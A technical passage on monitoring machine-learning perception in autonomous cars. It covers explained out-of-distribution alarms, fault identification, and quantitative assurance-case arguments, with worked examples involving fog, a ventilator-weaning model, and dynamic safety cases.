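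The product's confidence differed from the actual chance of safety by an average of 11 percentage points for the underwater vehicle and 13 for the mountain car. In the worst band of confidence values, it was about 18 points too high for both. Tuning the monitors to be more cautious removed this overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but raised the average error there to 31 points. The tuning hardly changed the overconfidence for the mountain car.

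The paper also gives a limit on the average error, provided that the system and monitors meet certain conditions:

average error ≤ *e*₁ + *e*₂ + *e*₃

Here *e*₁ is an upper bound on the chance that the system is safe when it behaves in a way the model doesn't cover, *e*₂ on the chance that it is safe when the model covers its behaviour but the assumptions are false, and *e*₃ on the combined monitor's error in judging the assumptions. The first two terms appear because the monitor treats a false assumption as a sign of danger, so every safe outcome under a false assumption counts as an error.

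These terms were small in the experiments. When an assumption was false, the underwater vehicle stayed safe in only 6% of cases and the mountain car in 18%. Fog seems to be a much weaker sign of failure. Even in the heaviest fog, the runway network that Dario and colleagues tested was right more often than not. If the car used its confidence in the visibility assumption as the chance of safety, it would often greatly underestimate that chance.

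### Two causes at once

When several things go wrong at once, the monitor has to identify all of them. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) distinguish fault detection (establishing that something is wrong) from fault identification (establishing what it is). They run several tests, each sensitive to particular faults, and look for a set of faults that explains all the results.

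One version chooses the smallest set of breaches that explains the failed tests. Suppose the car has a contrast test that fails in fog, a test of feet position that fails when the camera has moved, and a patch test that fails for unfamiliar pedestrians and sometimes in fog. If all three fail, fog and a moved camera are enough to explain the results. The smallest set therefore leaves out the unfamiliar pedestrian, even if one is standing in the road.

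A probabilistic version keeps that possibility open. If each cause acts on a test independently, the chance that the test passes is

P(pass) = Π (1 − *dᵢ*) × Π (1 − *aⱼ*)

where the first product covers the causes that are present and the second covers those that are absent. *dᵢ* is the chance that cause *i* makes the test fail, and *aⱼ* is the chance of a false alarm about cause *j*.

Suppose that 1% of pedestrians are of an unfamiliar kind, and that in clear air the patch test fails for 90% of them and 2% of ordinary pedestrians. Suppose also that fog alone makes the test fail 40% of the time. A failed test then raises the chance that a pedestrian is unfamiliar from 1% to 31% in clear air, but only to about 2% in fog, because fog causes most of the failures there. A failed test in fog is therefore weak evidence of an unfamiliar pedestrian, not evidence of an ordinary one, which is a reason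 to add a test that fog doesn't affect.

Antonante and colleagues show that the number of simultaneous faults a system can identify depends on how much its tests overlap. Their methods usually ran in under five milliseconds in a driving simulator, so a car could probably combine the tests between frames. However, the tests may become less reliable in fog. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) combined fog with unexpected obstacles and found that one network's detection varied with fog density, while another network was more robust.

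### Assumptions with no visible sign

Suppose the car's safety argument also includes the assumption that the road grips as well as it did in the braking tests. Black ice breaches this assumption, but an icy road can look like a wet one, so the detector may raise no alarm, and an explanation of the image cannot reveal the ice. The translation table would list "none" under observable signs in the image.

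Engineers can sometimes replace such an assumption with a stricter one that the car can check. Ruchkin and colleagues allow for this, since the assumptions they monitor only have to be strict enough to guarantee the original one. For example, the car could require an air temperature above 5 °C, but this would prevent many safe drives in cold weather. The rule also makes ice unlikely but doesn't rule out oil, so the engineers would need another check for a slippery road, such as wheel slip under light braking.

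*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* suggests watching for trends such as rising uncertainty or more frequent interventions, even if no single event counts as a failure. These trends could reveal a gradual failure before anyone knows which assumption is involved.

A small breach may also be too subtle to trigger an alarm. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* found light fog difficult to detect, though the fog had little effect on how well the networks labelled the scene. Missing such a breach may do little harm, but a car that reported "no breach" would still be wrong about whether it was within its stated limit.

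### Causes nobody listed

Antonante and colleagues point out that engineers can always add an "unknown failure mode" to their list, but any probability they assign to it is a judgement.

An unlisted cause also makes the listed ones less certain. Suppose a new road treatment leaves a pale film on windscreens after the engineers have measured the error rates. If the film adds 50 false reports of fog to the earlier example, the chance of a breach when the explanation names fog falls from 59% to about 42%. The car would keep reporting 59% until someone compared its reports with the actual weather.

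A broad assumption can help detect hazards that nobody anticipated. Ruchkin and colleagues argue that their method needs no complete list of hazards, provided that the assumptions are relevant to safety and the monitors are accurate. For example, a stuck fin, a strong current or a tangled net could make the underwater vehicle move differently from its model, and the monitor for A2 could detect any of them, even one that nobody had listed.

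A broad breach such as "the vehicle isn't moving as predicted" doesn't identify what to repair, so engineers can combine broad assumptions with specific ones. If only the broad assumption fails, the system can respond cautiously until someone finds the cause.

### Why engineers usually infer a failed requirement

The car cannot directly observe that the network has missed a pedestrian, because it relies on the network to find pedestrians. *Lost in Fog* has a similar limitation. Its alarm compares the reasoning for a degraded image with the reasoning for a clean copy, which a car on the road doesn't have. The paper suggests comparing the reasoning for consecutive frames instead.

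A second sensor helps only partly. Antonante and colleagues describe a test that compares the obstacles found by a camera with those found by lidar. As with the traffic-sign rules, a disagreement doesn't show which sensor is wrong. The test also passes if both sensors miss the same pedestrian.

The car may sometimes discover a failure afterwards. Suppose it is travelling at 70 km/h and first detects a pedestrian 30 metres ahead. If she was standing there in plain view all along, the car came within 50 metres of her about one second earlier, so the network missed her in about ten frames. But if she had just stepped out from behind a van, the car's record could look much the same without any failure. If the network never detects a pedestrian, this check cannot reveal that it missed one.

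Waiting for proof would also leave less time to respond. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) describes safety monitors that predict whether a component's outputs may lead to a violation, and notes that the prediction must come early enough for the system or its user to prevent the violation. The monitor infers a likely failure from the conditions and the component's behaviour.

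An invented calculation shows how uncertain this inference can be. Suppose the network misses 1% of pedestrians within 50 metres in good visibility and 10% when visibility is below 100 metres. If an explained alarm gives a 59% chance of low visibility, the chance of missing a particular pedestrian is

0.59 × 10% + 0.41 × 1% ≈ 6.3%

Before the alarm, when the chance of low visibility was 1%, the chance of missing a pedestrian was about 1.1%. That risk has risen nearly sixfold, which is a good reason to slow down, but the network would still detect most pedestrians. The car could accurately report "visibility is probably below 100 m, and missed pedestrians are more likely", but it would not have grounds to report that the network had missed someone.

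## What the explanation contributes to an assurance case

When an explained alarm gives a 59% chance that visibility is below 100 metres, the car can slow down. The engineers who accepted the car also have to decide what the alarm means for their safety case. That depends on which claim in it the explanation is relevant to.

### Three uses in the car's argument

A small version of the car's safety argument has six claims:

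1. The network detects pedestrians within 50 metres often enough throughout the operational design domain.
2. It did so on independent test images.
3. Conditions on the road match those in the test images, or the car responds safely when they don't.
4. The OOD detector raises an alarm when visibility, the camera angle or the kinds of pedestrian depart from what the engineers assumed.
5. The car responds to the alarm soon enough to keep the risk acceptable.
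6. Engineers correct the case when experience on the road contradicts it.

Claims 2, 3 and 6 support claim 1, and claims 4 and 5 support the second half of claim 3. Explanations can contribute to this argument at three different times, and each contribution depends on a further claim.

| Time | What the explanation contributes | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | Alarms on test images with added fog come from the fog, which supports claim 4 | The explanation is faithful, and the added fog resembles real fog |
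| In operation | Visibility is probably below 100 m, which counts against an assumption | Engineers know how often the explainer is wrong on real alarms, and the answer arrives in time |
| Afterwards | Many alarms come from construction workers, which is a reason to change the training data | People have checked the images, and the logged alarms are a fair sample |

Before deployment, engineers could support claim 4 without explaining the alarms, by adding fog to images and counting how many alarms result. But if the fog software also leaves a faint border around each image, the detector may be reacting to the border rather than the fog, and a faithful explanation would show this.

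A correct diagnosis may be enough while the car is operating, but engineers who review the alarms later also need a faithful explanation. Suppose faithful explanations attribute 200 logged alarms to tree shadows, and the engineers can see from the images that no assumption was false. They should then add images with tree shadows to the detector's training data and leave the operational design domain unchanged.

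### A decision aid for patients on ventilators

Hodge and colleagues cite two works for their proposal. One of them, *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2022), contains a partial safety argument that uses explanations as evidence.

The paper's example is a network that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a mechanical ventilator within the next hour. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, while waiting too long keeps the patient at risk of complications such as pneumonia. The safety requirement is that the prediction is timely.

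The team compared six kinds of model on the same hospital records. A convolutional neural network had an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.827 for logistic regression, which people can read directly, and 0.808 for a decision tree. The team chose the neural network for its performance and used three explanation methods to make up for its opacity.

#### Which training examples did harm

The first method helped the team decide whether to train on patients whose tube had to be reinserted within 48 hours. Doctors may have removed the tube too early in these cases, so the records could teach the network to do the same. The team trained one network with these patients and one without, then picked a test patient on whom the two disagreed. The network trained with these patients wrongly predicted that the test patient was ready to have the tube removed.

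An influence function estimates how the error on one test patient would change if a training example counted slightly more:

I(*z*, *z*_test) = −∇L(*z*_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

L is the network's error, ∇L is its gradient with respect to the network's weights, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the error. A positive value means training example *z* made the prediction worse. Three of the 15 most harmful examples came from patients whose tube had to be reinserted, and the team left this group out of the final training data.

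This is thin evidence. The team chose a test patient on whom the network trained with the failed cases was wrong, so those cases were likely to look harmful. A patient on whom the other network was wrong might have suggested the opposite.

#### Which measurements mattered

The second method, DeepLIFT, compares the network's activations for a patient with its activations for a reference input, and divides the difference among the patient's measurements. The most important feature, averaged over all the data, was a score for how sedated the patient is. The fraction of oxygen in the air supplied came second, followed by the ventilator's mode and two airway pressures. Ethnicity, gender and age had almost no influence. This ranking was broadly consistent with clinicians' views and with a published checklist for weaning patients.

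The reference input was an imaginary patient with the lowest recorded value of every measurement. No real patient is likely to look like that. A different reference could also change the ranking, just as the result changes when engineers cover part of an image with a different fill.

#### How much had to change

The third method produced counterfactuals for a 78-year-old woman, which are sets of changes to her measurements that reverse the network's prediction. The network's output for her was 0.93, and anything above 0.5 meant that ventilation should continue. Two of the three counterfactuals changed five measurements and one changed nine. All three included a successful trial of breathing without help.

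Jia and colleagues conclude that at least five features have to change, which they take as a sign of robustness for this patient. But the software produced only three counterfactuals and may have missed a smaller change. The team acknowledges that one patient cannot show that the whole model is robust.

#### Where the explanations sit in the argument

The team drew the argument as a tree of claims. The top claim is that the model meets its safety requirement, and the branches follow the stages of development. Explanations support three of the narrow claims:

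| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The choice of trained model respects the safety requirement | Influential training examples |
| The model's predictions rest on valid clinical associations | Ranking of the measurements |
| The model is robust | Counterfactuals |

The claim that the model performs well rests on the AUROC, not on the explanations. The explanations also don't support the claims about data quality and correct software, which the team left undeveloped.

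For two of the three, the argument includes a claim that the explanation method was a reasonable choice. The car's argument needs the same claim. Engineers who submit a heatmap as evidence that the detector responds to fog should also submit the tests that the heatmap method passed on that detector.

Jia and colleagues find explanations valuable but "not sufficient in themselves to assure safety". A hospital would often need clinical trials and regulatory approval as well. Explanations describe what a model does, and someone with medical knowledge has to judge whether it should do that. Developers also have to produce new explanations whenever they update the model.

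### Two references that don't explain an alarm

The ventilator study explains only the network's predictions. It has no OOD detector, so none of its explanations could show that a patient is unlike those in the training data. Suppose the network was trained only on adults and a child arrives in the ward. The explanation might correctly show that the prediction depended on sedation and oxygen, and a clinician might find that sensible, even though the evidence for the model doesn't cover children.

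The other reference, a review by Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2025), covers how autonomous vehicles should explain their behaviour to people. Hodge and colleagues also cite it for the point that explanations must suit the stakeholder, the task and the system's level of autonomy. This advice is useful for writing a message to a driver, but it doesn't explain how to identify a false assumption from an OOD score.

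The proposal that explained alarms can reveal breaches therefore extends this work by analogy. The analogy partly holds, because engineers could keep the structure of the ventilator argument and explain S(*x*) instead of the prediction. However, doctors had already written down which measurements should matter for weaning, and engineers have no established list of what should make a road image unfamiliar. The closest substitute is a set of causes that engineers add to the images deliberately, such as fog.

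### A detector without explanations, and explanations without a detector

SMIRK's safety case does include an out-of-distribution detector, but the evidence for the detector is rates measured on test images and in simulation, not explanations of individual alarms. The safety argument has no separate claim that the detector rejects objects for the right reason. Explanations of the alarms about the construction worker could have supported or contradicted such a claim before anyone accepted the system.

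For hospital software in Britain, Gigiu proposes including explanations in each of the safety documents that NHS standards already require, but these explain the model's outputs rather than OOD alarms. The right-hand column of this table adapts the idea to the car's OOD alarms.

| Stage | NHS document | What the explanations should show | Question for the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying hazards | Hazard log | Which inputs the model relies on | Does the detector reject people in work clothes? |
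| Validation | Clinical risk management file | Whether individual predictions have sensible reasons | Do alarms on foggy test images come from the fog? |
| Clinical evaluation | Clinical evaluation report | Whether clinicians can use the explanations | Do drivers understand the message? |
| Controlling risks | Clinical safety case | How the model's reasoning relates to the safety argument | Which assumption does each named cause affect? |
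| Monitoring after release | Surveillance plan and reports | Whether the explanations change over time | Has the mix of named causes changed? |

In Gigiu's simulated example, a model warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Explanations combined over many patients showed that the model gave too much weight to age and white blood cell count, and too little to breathing rate and lactate, which builds up in the blood, so the model might miss patients with unusual symptoms. The developers recorded this in the hazard log, added data and retrained the model. New explanations showed that the retrained model weighted these factors in a more balanced way, and the developers added those explanations to the safety case.

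Explanations are well suited to the hazard log because an entry needs only a plausible danger. An explanation that suggests SMIRK mistakes workers for objects would justify an entry even if such explanations were wrong half the time, since engineers would then investigate. The same explanation would be poor support for a claim that the detector is safe. Gigiu makes a similar distinction by treating explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive".

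The proposal also recommends giving clinicians a simple explanation, safety officers a detailed record, and developers the technical diagnostics. For the car, the driver might see "Poor visibility, slowing down", while the engineers might see how much brightness, contrast and horizon height each contributed to the alarm.

### Putting a number on the argument

Some claims in an assurance case contain a number, such as the highest acceptable chance of a dangerous failure. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) shows how evidence from operation can change what developers have to prove in testing.

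Their invented example is a network that recognises stop signs on public roads in Germany. A dangerous failure occurs when it misses a stop sign and gives no warning that it might be wrong. The chance of such a failure must be at most 0.002, and the developers want 99.99% confidence in the test result. With 100,000 test images of stop signs, they can accept the network only if it misses fewer than 149. A rate of 0.002 would allow 200 misses, but the developers need a margin because the network might have done well on the test by chance.

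The car may also leave the conditions that the tests cover, by crossing into France or by meeting a redesigned sign. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst, which is that the network always fails there. Two kinds of runtime check can then recover some of the loss. The full condition is approximately

*m*(1 − *q* − *d*) + *q*(1 − *g*) ≤ 0.002

where *m* is the upper bound on the miss rate from testing, *q* is the chance that the car is outside its tested conditions, *d* is the share of misses for which the system gives a warning, and *g* is the share of use outside the tested conditions that it detects. Each row below adds one more consideration to those above it.

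| Consideration added | Highest allowed value of *m* |
|---|---|
| Tests alone | 0.0020 |
| The car is outside its tested conditions 0.05% of the time | 0.0015 |
| Warnings catch at least 30% of misses | 0.0021 |
| A position check catches 49.5% of use outside the tested conditions | 0.0025 |
| Up to 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.0015 |

The 30% comes from a sample of about 200 misses. The system detected 85 of them, or over 42%, but only 30% is safe to claim at the required confidence. The position check uses satellite positioning to determine whether the car is in Germany. It detects 99% of drives abroad, and these make up half of all use outside the tested conditions. The last row removes the benefit of the position check, because a wrong label might hide a miss.

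#### Why an OOD detector doesn't count

The formula includes the position check, but Kläs and colleagues consider it questionable to include an advanced OOD detector. To estimate *g* for such a detector, developers would need a representative sample of everything outside the tested conditions, which nobody has. They can measure how often the detector gives false alarms and whether it does better than another detector on certain images, but not what share of all inputs outside the tested conditions it will catch. Kläs and colleagues still recommend using these detectors as a last line of defence, though the formula's result doesn't account for them.

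Naming a condition avoids part of this problem. Engineers can't sample every unfamiliar condition the car might encounter, but they can collect images in many kinds of fog and measure how often the detector flags them. If fog made up half of all use outside the tested conditions, they could treat the detector's result on fog much as Kläs and colleagues treat the position check.

The explanation doesn't improve this number, however. Suppose the detector flags 90% of foggy images and the explanation names fog in 80% of those alarms. A car that responds to every alarm handles 90% of the fog, so *g* is 0.45 and the highest allowed *m*, before any allowance for wrong labels, is about 0.0025. A car that responds only when the explanation names fog handles 72%, so *g* is 0.36 and the limit falls to 0.0024, which is slightly worse. But this car makes fewer unnecessary responses, as the earlier calculation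 with 10,000 frames showed.

#### Correcting the estimate of the conditions

Explained alarms can contribute more to *q*, the chance that the car is outside its tested conditions. Developers have to estimate *q* before they have much experience on the road. Suppose they put it at 0.0005 and testing gives an *m* of 0.0012. Without any runtime checks, the chance of a dangerous failure is at most

0.0012 × 0.9995 + 0.0005 ≈ 0.0017

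which meets the target. A year later, engineers check the images behind a sample of explained alarms and find that fog is more common than anyone expected. The corrected *q* is 0.001, and the bound rises to about 0.0022. The network hasn't changed and the old test results are still correct, but they no longer support the claim.

Engineers could make the same correction from unexplained alarms, but they would have to look at every image. The explanation sorts thousands of alarms into groups, so people can check a sample instead. The log alone would give too low an estimate of how often fog occurs, because it leaves out fog that raised no alarm.

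### Splitting the number by situation

A single failure rate can hide the conditions in which the network does badly. *CUBICS* divides the operational design domain into situations, such as fog at dusk or rain at night, and keeps a separate estimate for each. If a network has succeeded *r* times and failed *s* times in a situation, the estimated chance of success is

E = (*r* + *aW*) / (*r* + *s* + *W*)

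*a* is the chance of success that engineers would assume without data, and *W* sets how much weight this assumption gets. With *a* = 0.5 and *W* = 2, the formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. The share *W*/(*r* + *s* + *W*) measures how much of the estimate still lacks evidence.

The method's developers applied this to a network that finds people in street images.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated chance of finding a person | Share without evidence |
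|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% | 0.01% |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% | 0.05% |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58% | 0.5% |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% | 8% |

The overall figure looks precise but gives almost no information about fog. The figure for fog is based on only 22 people, so changing *a* from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the estimate from 22% to 28%. This would be a good reason to exclude fog at dusk from the car's operating conditions until engineers had more data. The counts include people at any distance, so they don't show how often the network would miss someone within 50 metres.

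#### What a wrongly named fog does to the estimate

When the car's situation on the road is uncertain, *CUBICS* divides each result between the possible situations. If there is an 80% chance of fog and a 20% chance of clear weather, one missed person adds 0.8 misses to the record for fog and 0.2 to the record for clear weather. An explained alarm could supply these percentages.

The explainer's mistakes would push the estimate in a dangerous direction. Suppose the network finds 25% of people in fog and 65% in clear weather, and 59% of the frames where the explanation names fog really are foggy. In those frames, the network finds

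0.59 × 25% + 0.41 × 65% ≈ 41%

of the people. If engineers used these frames to estimate performance in fog, the network would look much better than it is. Giving each frame a weight of 0.59 instead of 1 doesn't remove the error, because the weight applies equally to people found and people missed.

The tests in *CUBICS* show the same effect. When the researchers moved results from clear days into the record for fog at dawn, the estimate for fog rose. Even small amounts raised it visibly because there were so few real fog results to dilute them. *CUBICS* treats this mainly as a loss of useful detail, but it matters more in a safety case because the error makes the worst situation look safer.

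Engineers also need to know whether the network succeeded. The figures in the table come from images that people had labelled, and the researchers tested updating over time only in a 5,000-step simulation where the situation and the result were known with certainty. Explained alarms can help choose which images from the road to label, but people still have to label them.

The number of situations grows quickly with the number of conditions. Ten conditions with two values each give 1,024 situations, most of which would have few results or none. Old results count as much as new ones, so the estimate would respond slowly if the network's performance declined. The total also leaves out any situation that nobody listed, such as smoke from a field fire.

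### The first seconds after an alarm

Hodge and colleagues want developers to plan, for every alert, the immediate action, an assessment of its impact, and the steps that will fix the cause. A car has seconds to act, but engineers can assess a logged alarm over days, and revising the safety case may take months.

For the first response, Kläs and colleagues list several options. The system could slow down, ask the driver to take over, or stop in a safe place. It could also switch to a simpler algorithm that works less well but has stronger evidence of safety.

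The time available depends on the alarm. For example, a car travelling at 70 km/h might detect a pedestrian 50 metres ahead, with the OOD detector flagging the patch around her. If the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared on a dry road, it needs about 27 metres to stop. The other 23 metres leave 1.2 seconds before the brakes must take hold. On a wet road, with braking at 5 metres per second squared, only about 0.6 seconds remain.

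Some of the methods described earlier could meet this limit. Yang and colleagues' detector takes about a quarter of a second to collect five flagged frames. The detector that distinguished rain from brightness needed about one second, which is too slow on the wet road. Pohland and Tomlin's language model gave accurate explanations after training, but that doesn't mean it could answer in time.

Average explanation times aren't enough for the safety case either. If the explanation usually takes 20 milliseconds but occasionally takes two seconds, claim 5 fails whenever the explanation is late. Hodge and colleagues report that very few papers on OOD detection give running times, and even fewer cover the worst case.

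In fog, the car can begin to slow down as soon as the alarm sounds, then use the explanation to choose between staying slow and asking the driver to take over. A wrong explanation then delays the right choice but doesn't stop the car from slowing down first. The main danger is an explanation that wrongly cancels the slowdown, so the car should need stronger evidence to speed up again than it needed to slow down.

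The flagged pedestrian is harder because neither response is clearly safe. Ignoring her could repeat SMIRK's failure with the construction worker, and braking hard for every flagged object would bring back ghost braking. A fast explanation would be most valuable here. The car could ease off for a few frames while it checked whether the features for a head and legs pointed to the right places, then brake hard or continue.

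The ventilator aid has a much easier task. It predicts whether a patient will be ready within the next hour, so a clinician would have time to read an explanation and examine the patient before deciding.

### Reviewing the logged alarms

To check after the drive whether the explanation was right, engineers need the image, the score, the explanation and the versions of the detector and explainer that were running. They also need records that don't depend on the detector, such as reports from the nearest weather station. Gigiu recommends linking each stored explanation to the exact model and data used to produce it. Without that link, an engineer who reruns an old image on a newer detector may get a different explanation and wrongly conclude that the log is faulty.

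The strength of the evidence depends partly on which alarms engineers check. If they checked only alarms attributed to fog, they would find false reports of fog but miss foggy drives whose alarms were attributed to something else. They should also check some alarms attributed to other causes and some frames that raised no alarm.

The review can correct several parts of the case. It shows how often the explainer is wrong on real alarms, a rate the car needs for its next decision. It also improves the estimate of how common fog is, and may reveal a cause missing from the table that links explanations to assumptions, such as the film that a new road treatment leaves on windscreens.

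A change in the mix of causes can be informative before anyone checks the images. If horizon height accounts for 2% of one car's alarms in May and 40% in June, the car's camera has probably moved. If the share rises a little in every car on the same day, a software update is a more likely cause.

Safety standards also cover work after release. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024 for AI in road vehicles, includes measures for the period of operation. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits tied to claims in the safety case. For the car, one indicator could be the share of driving time with visibility below 100 metres. Explained alarms would let engineers count alarms separately for each assumption, provided they correct the counts for the explainer's errors.

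### Revising the case

A dynamic safety case is one that developers keep up to date with evidence from operation. *CUBICS* describes the aim as monitoring how the system behaves, looking for places where the argument lacks support, and updating the argument when the system or its environment changes. Hodge and colleagues say that a safety case needs maintenance throughout the system's life, citing *Safe autonomous systems in a changing world* (Buysse, Habli and colleagues, 2025), which is about putting dynamic safety cases into practice.

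Software can do some of this automatically. If the argument links the visibility assumption to claim 3, software can mark claim 3 as doubtful whenever confirmed reports of fog exceed a limit. It can also recalculate a failure rate. But it cannot decide from an explanation that the car should no longer drive in autumn, because that changes what the engineers accepted, and someone with authority has to approve the change.

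Engineers can respond to a confirmed alarm by changing the data, as with the construction workers, or by changing the operational design domain or the requirement. For example, they might narrow the domain so that the car doesn't start a journey when fog is forecast. Hodge and colleagues note that safety engineers currently respond to weakly covered conditions by refining the requirements or reducing the domain.

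Changing the requirement can keep the car useful in fog. If it never drives faster than 40 km/h when visibility is below 100 metres, it travels about 11 metres in the second before it brakes and another 12 while stopping on a wet road. It would then only need to detect pedestrians within 25 metres. The engineers would have to test the network again at that distance in fog and show that the car measures visibility well enough to apply the speed limit when required.

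Each revision can also make older evidence obsolete. Suppose the engineers add thousands of foggy images to the training data of both the network and the OOD detector. The detector then treats fog as familiar and stops flagging it, so the earlier explanations of its fog alarms no longer apply. If the safety case still assumes visibility of at least 100 metres, the car has lost its only warning that this assumption is false. The engineers have to revise the assumption, using new tests in fog, or add another way to measure visibility.
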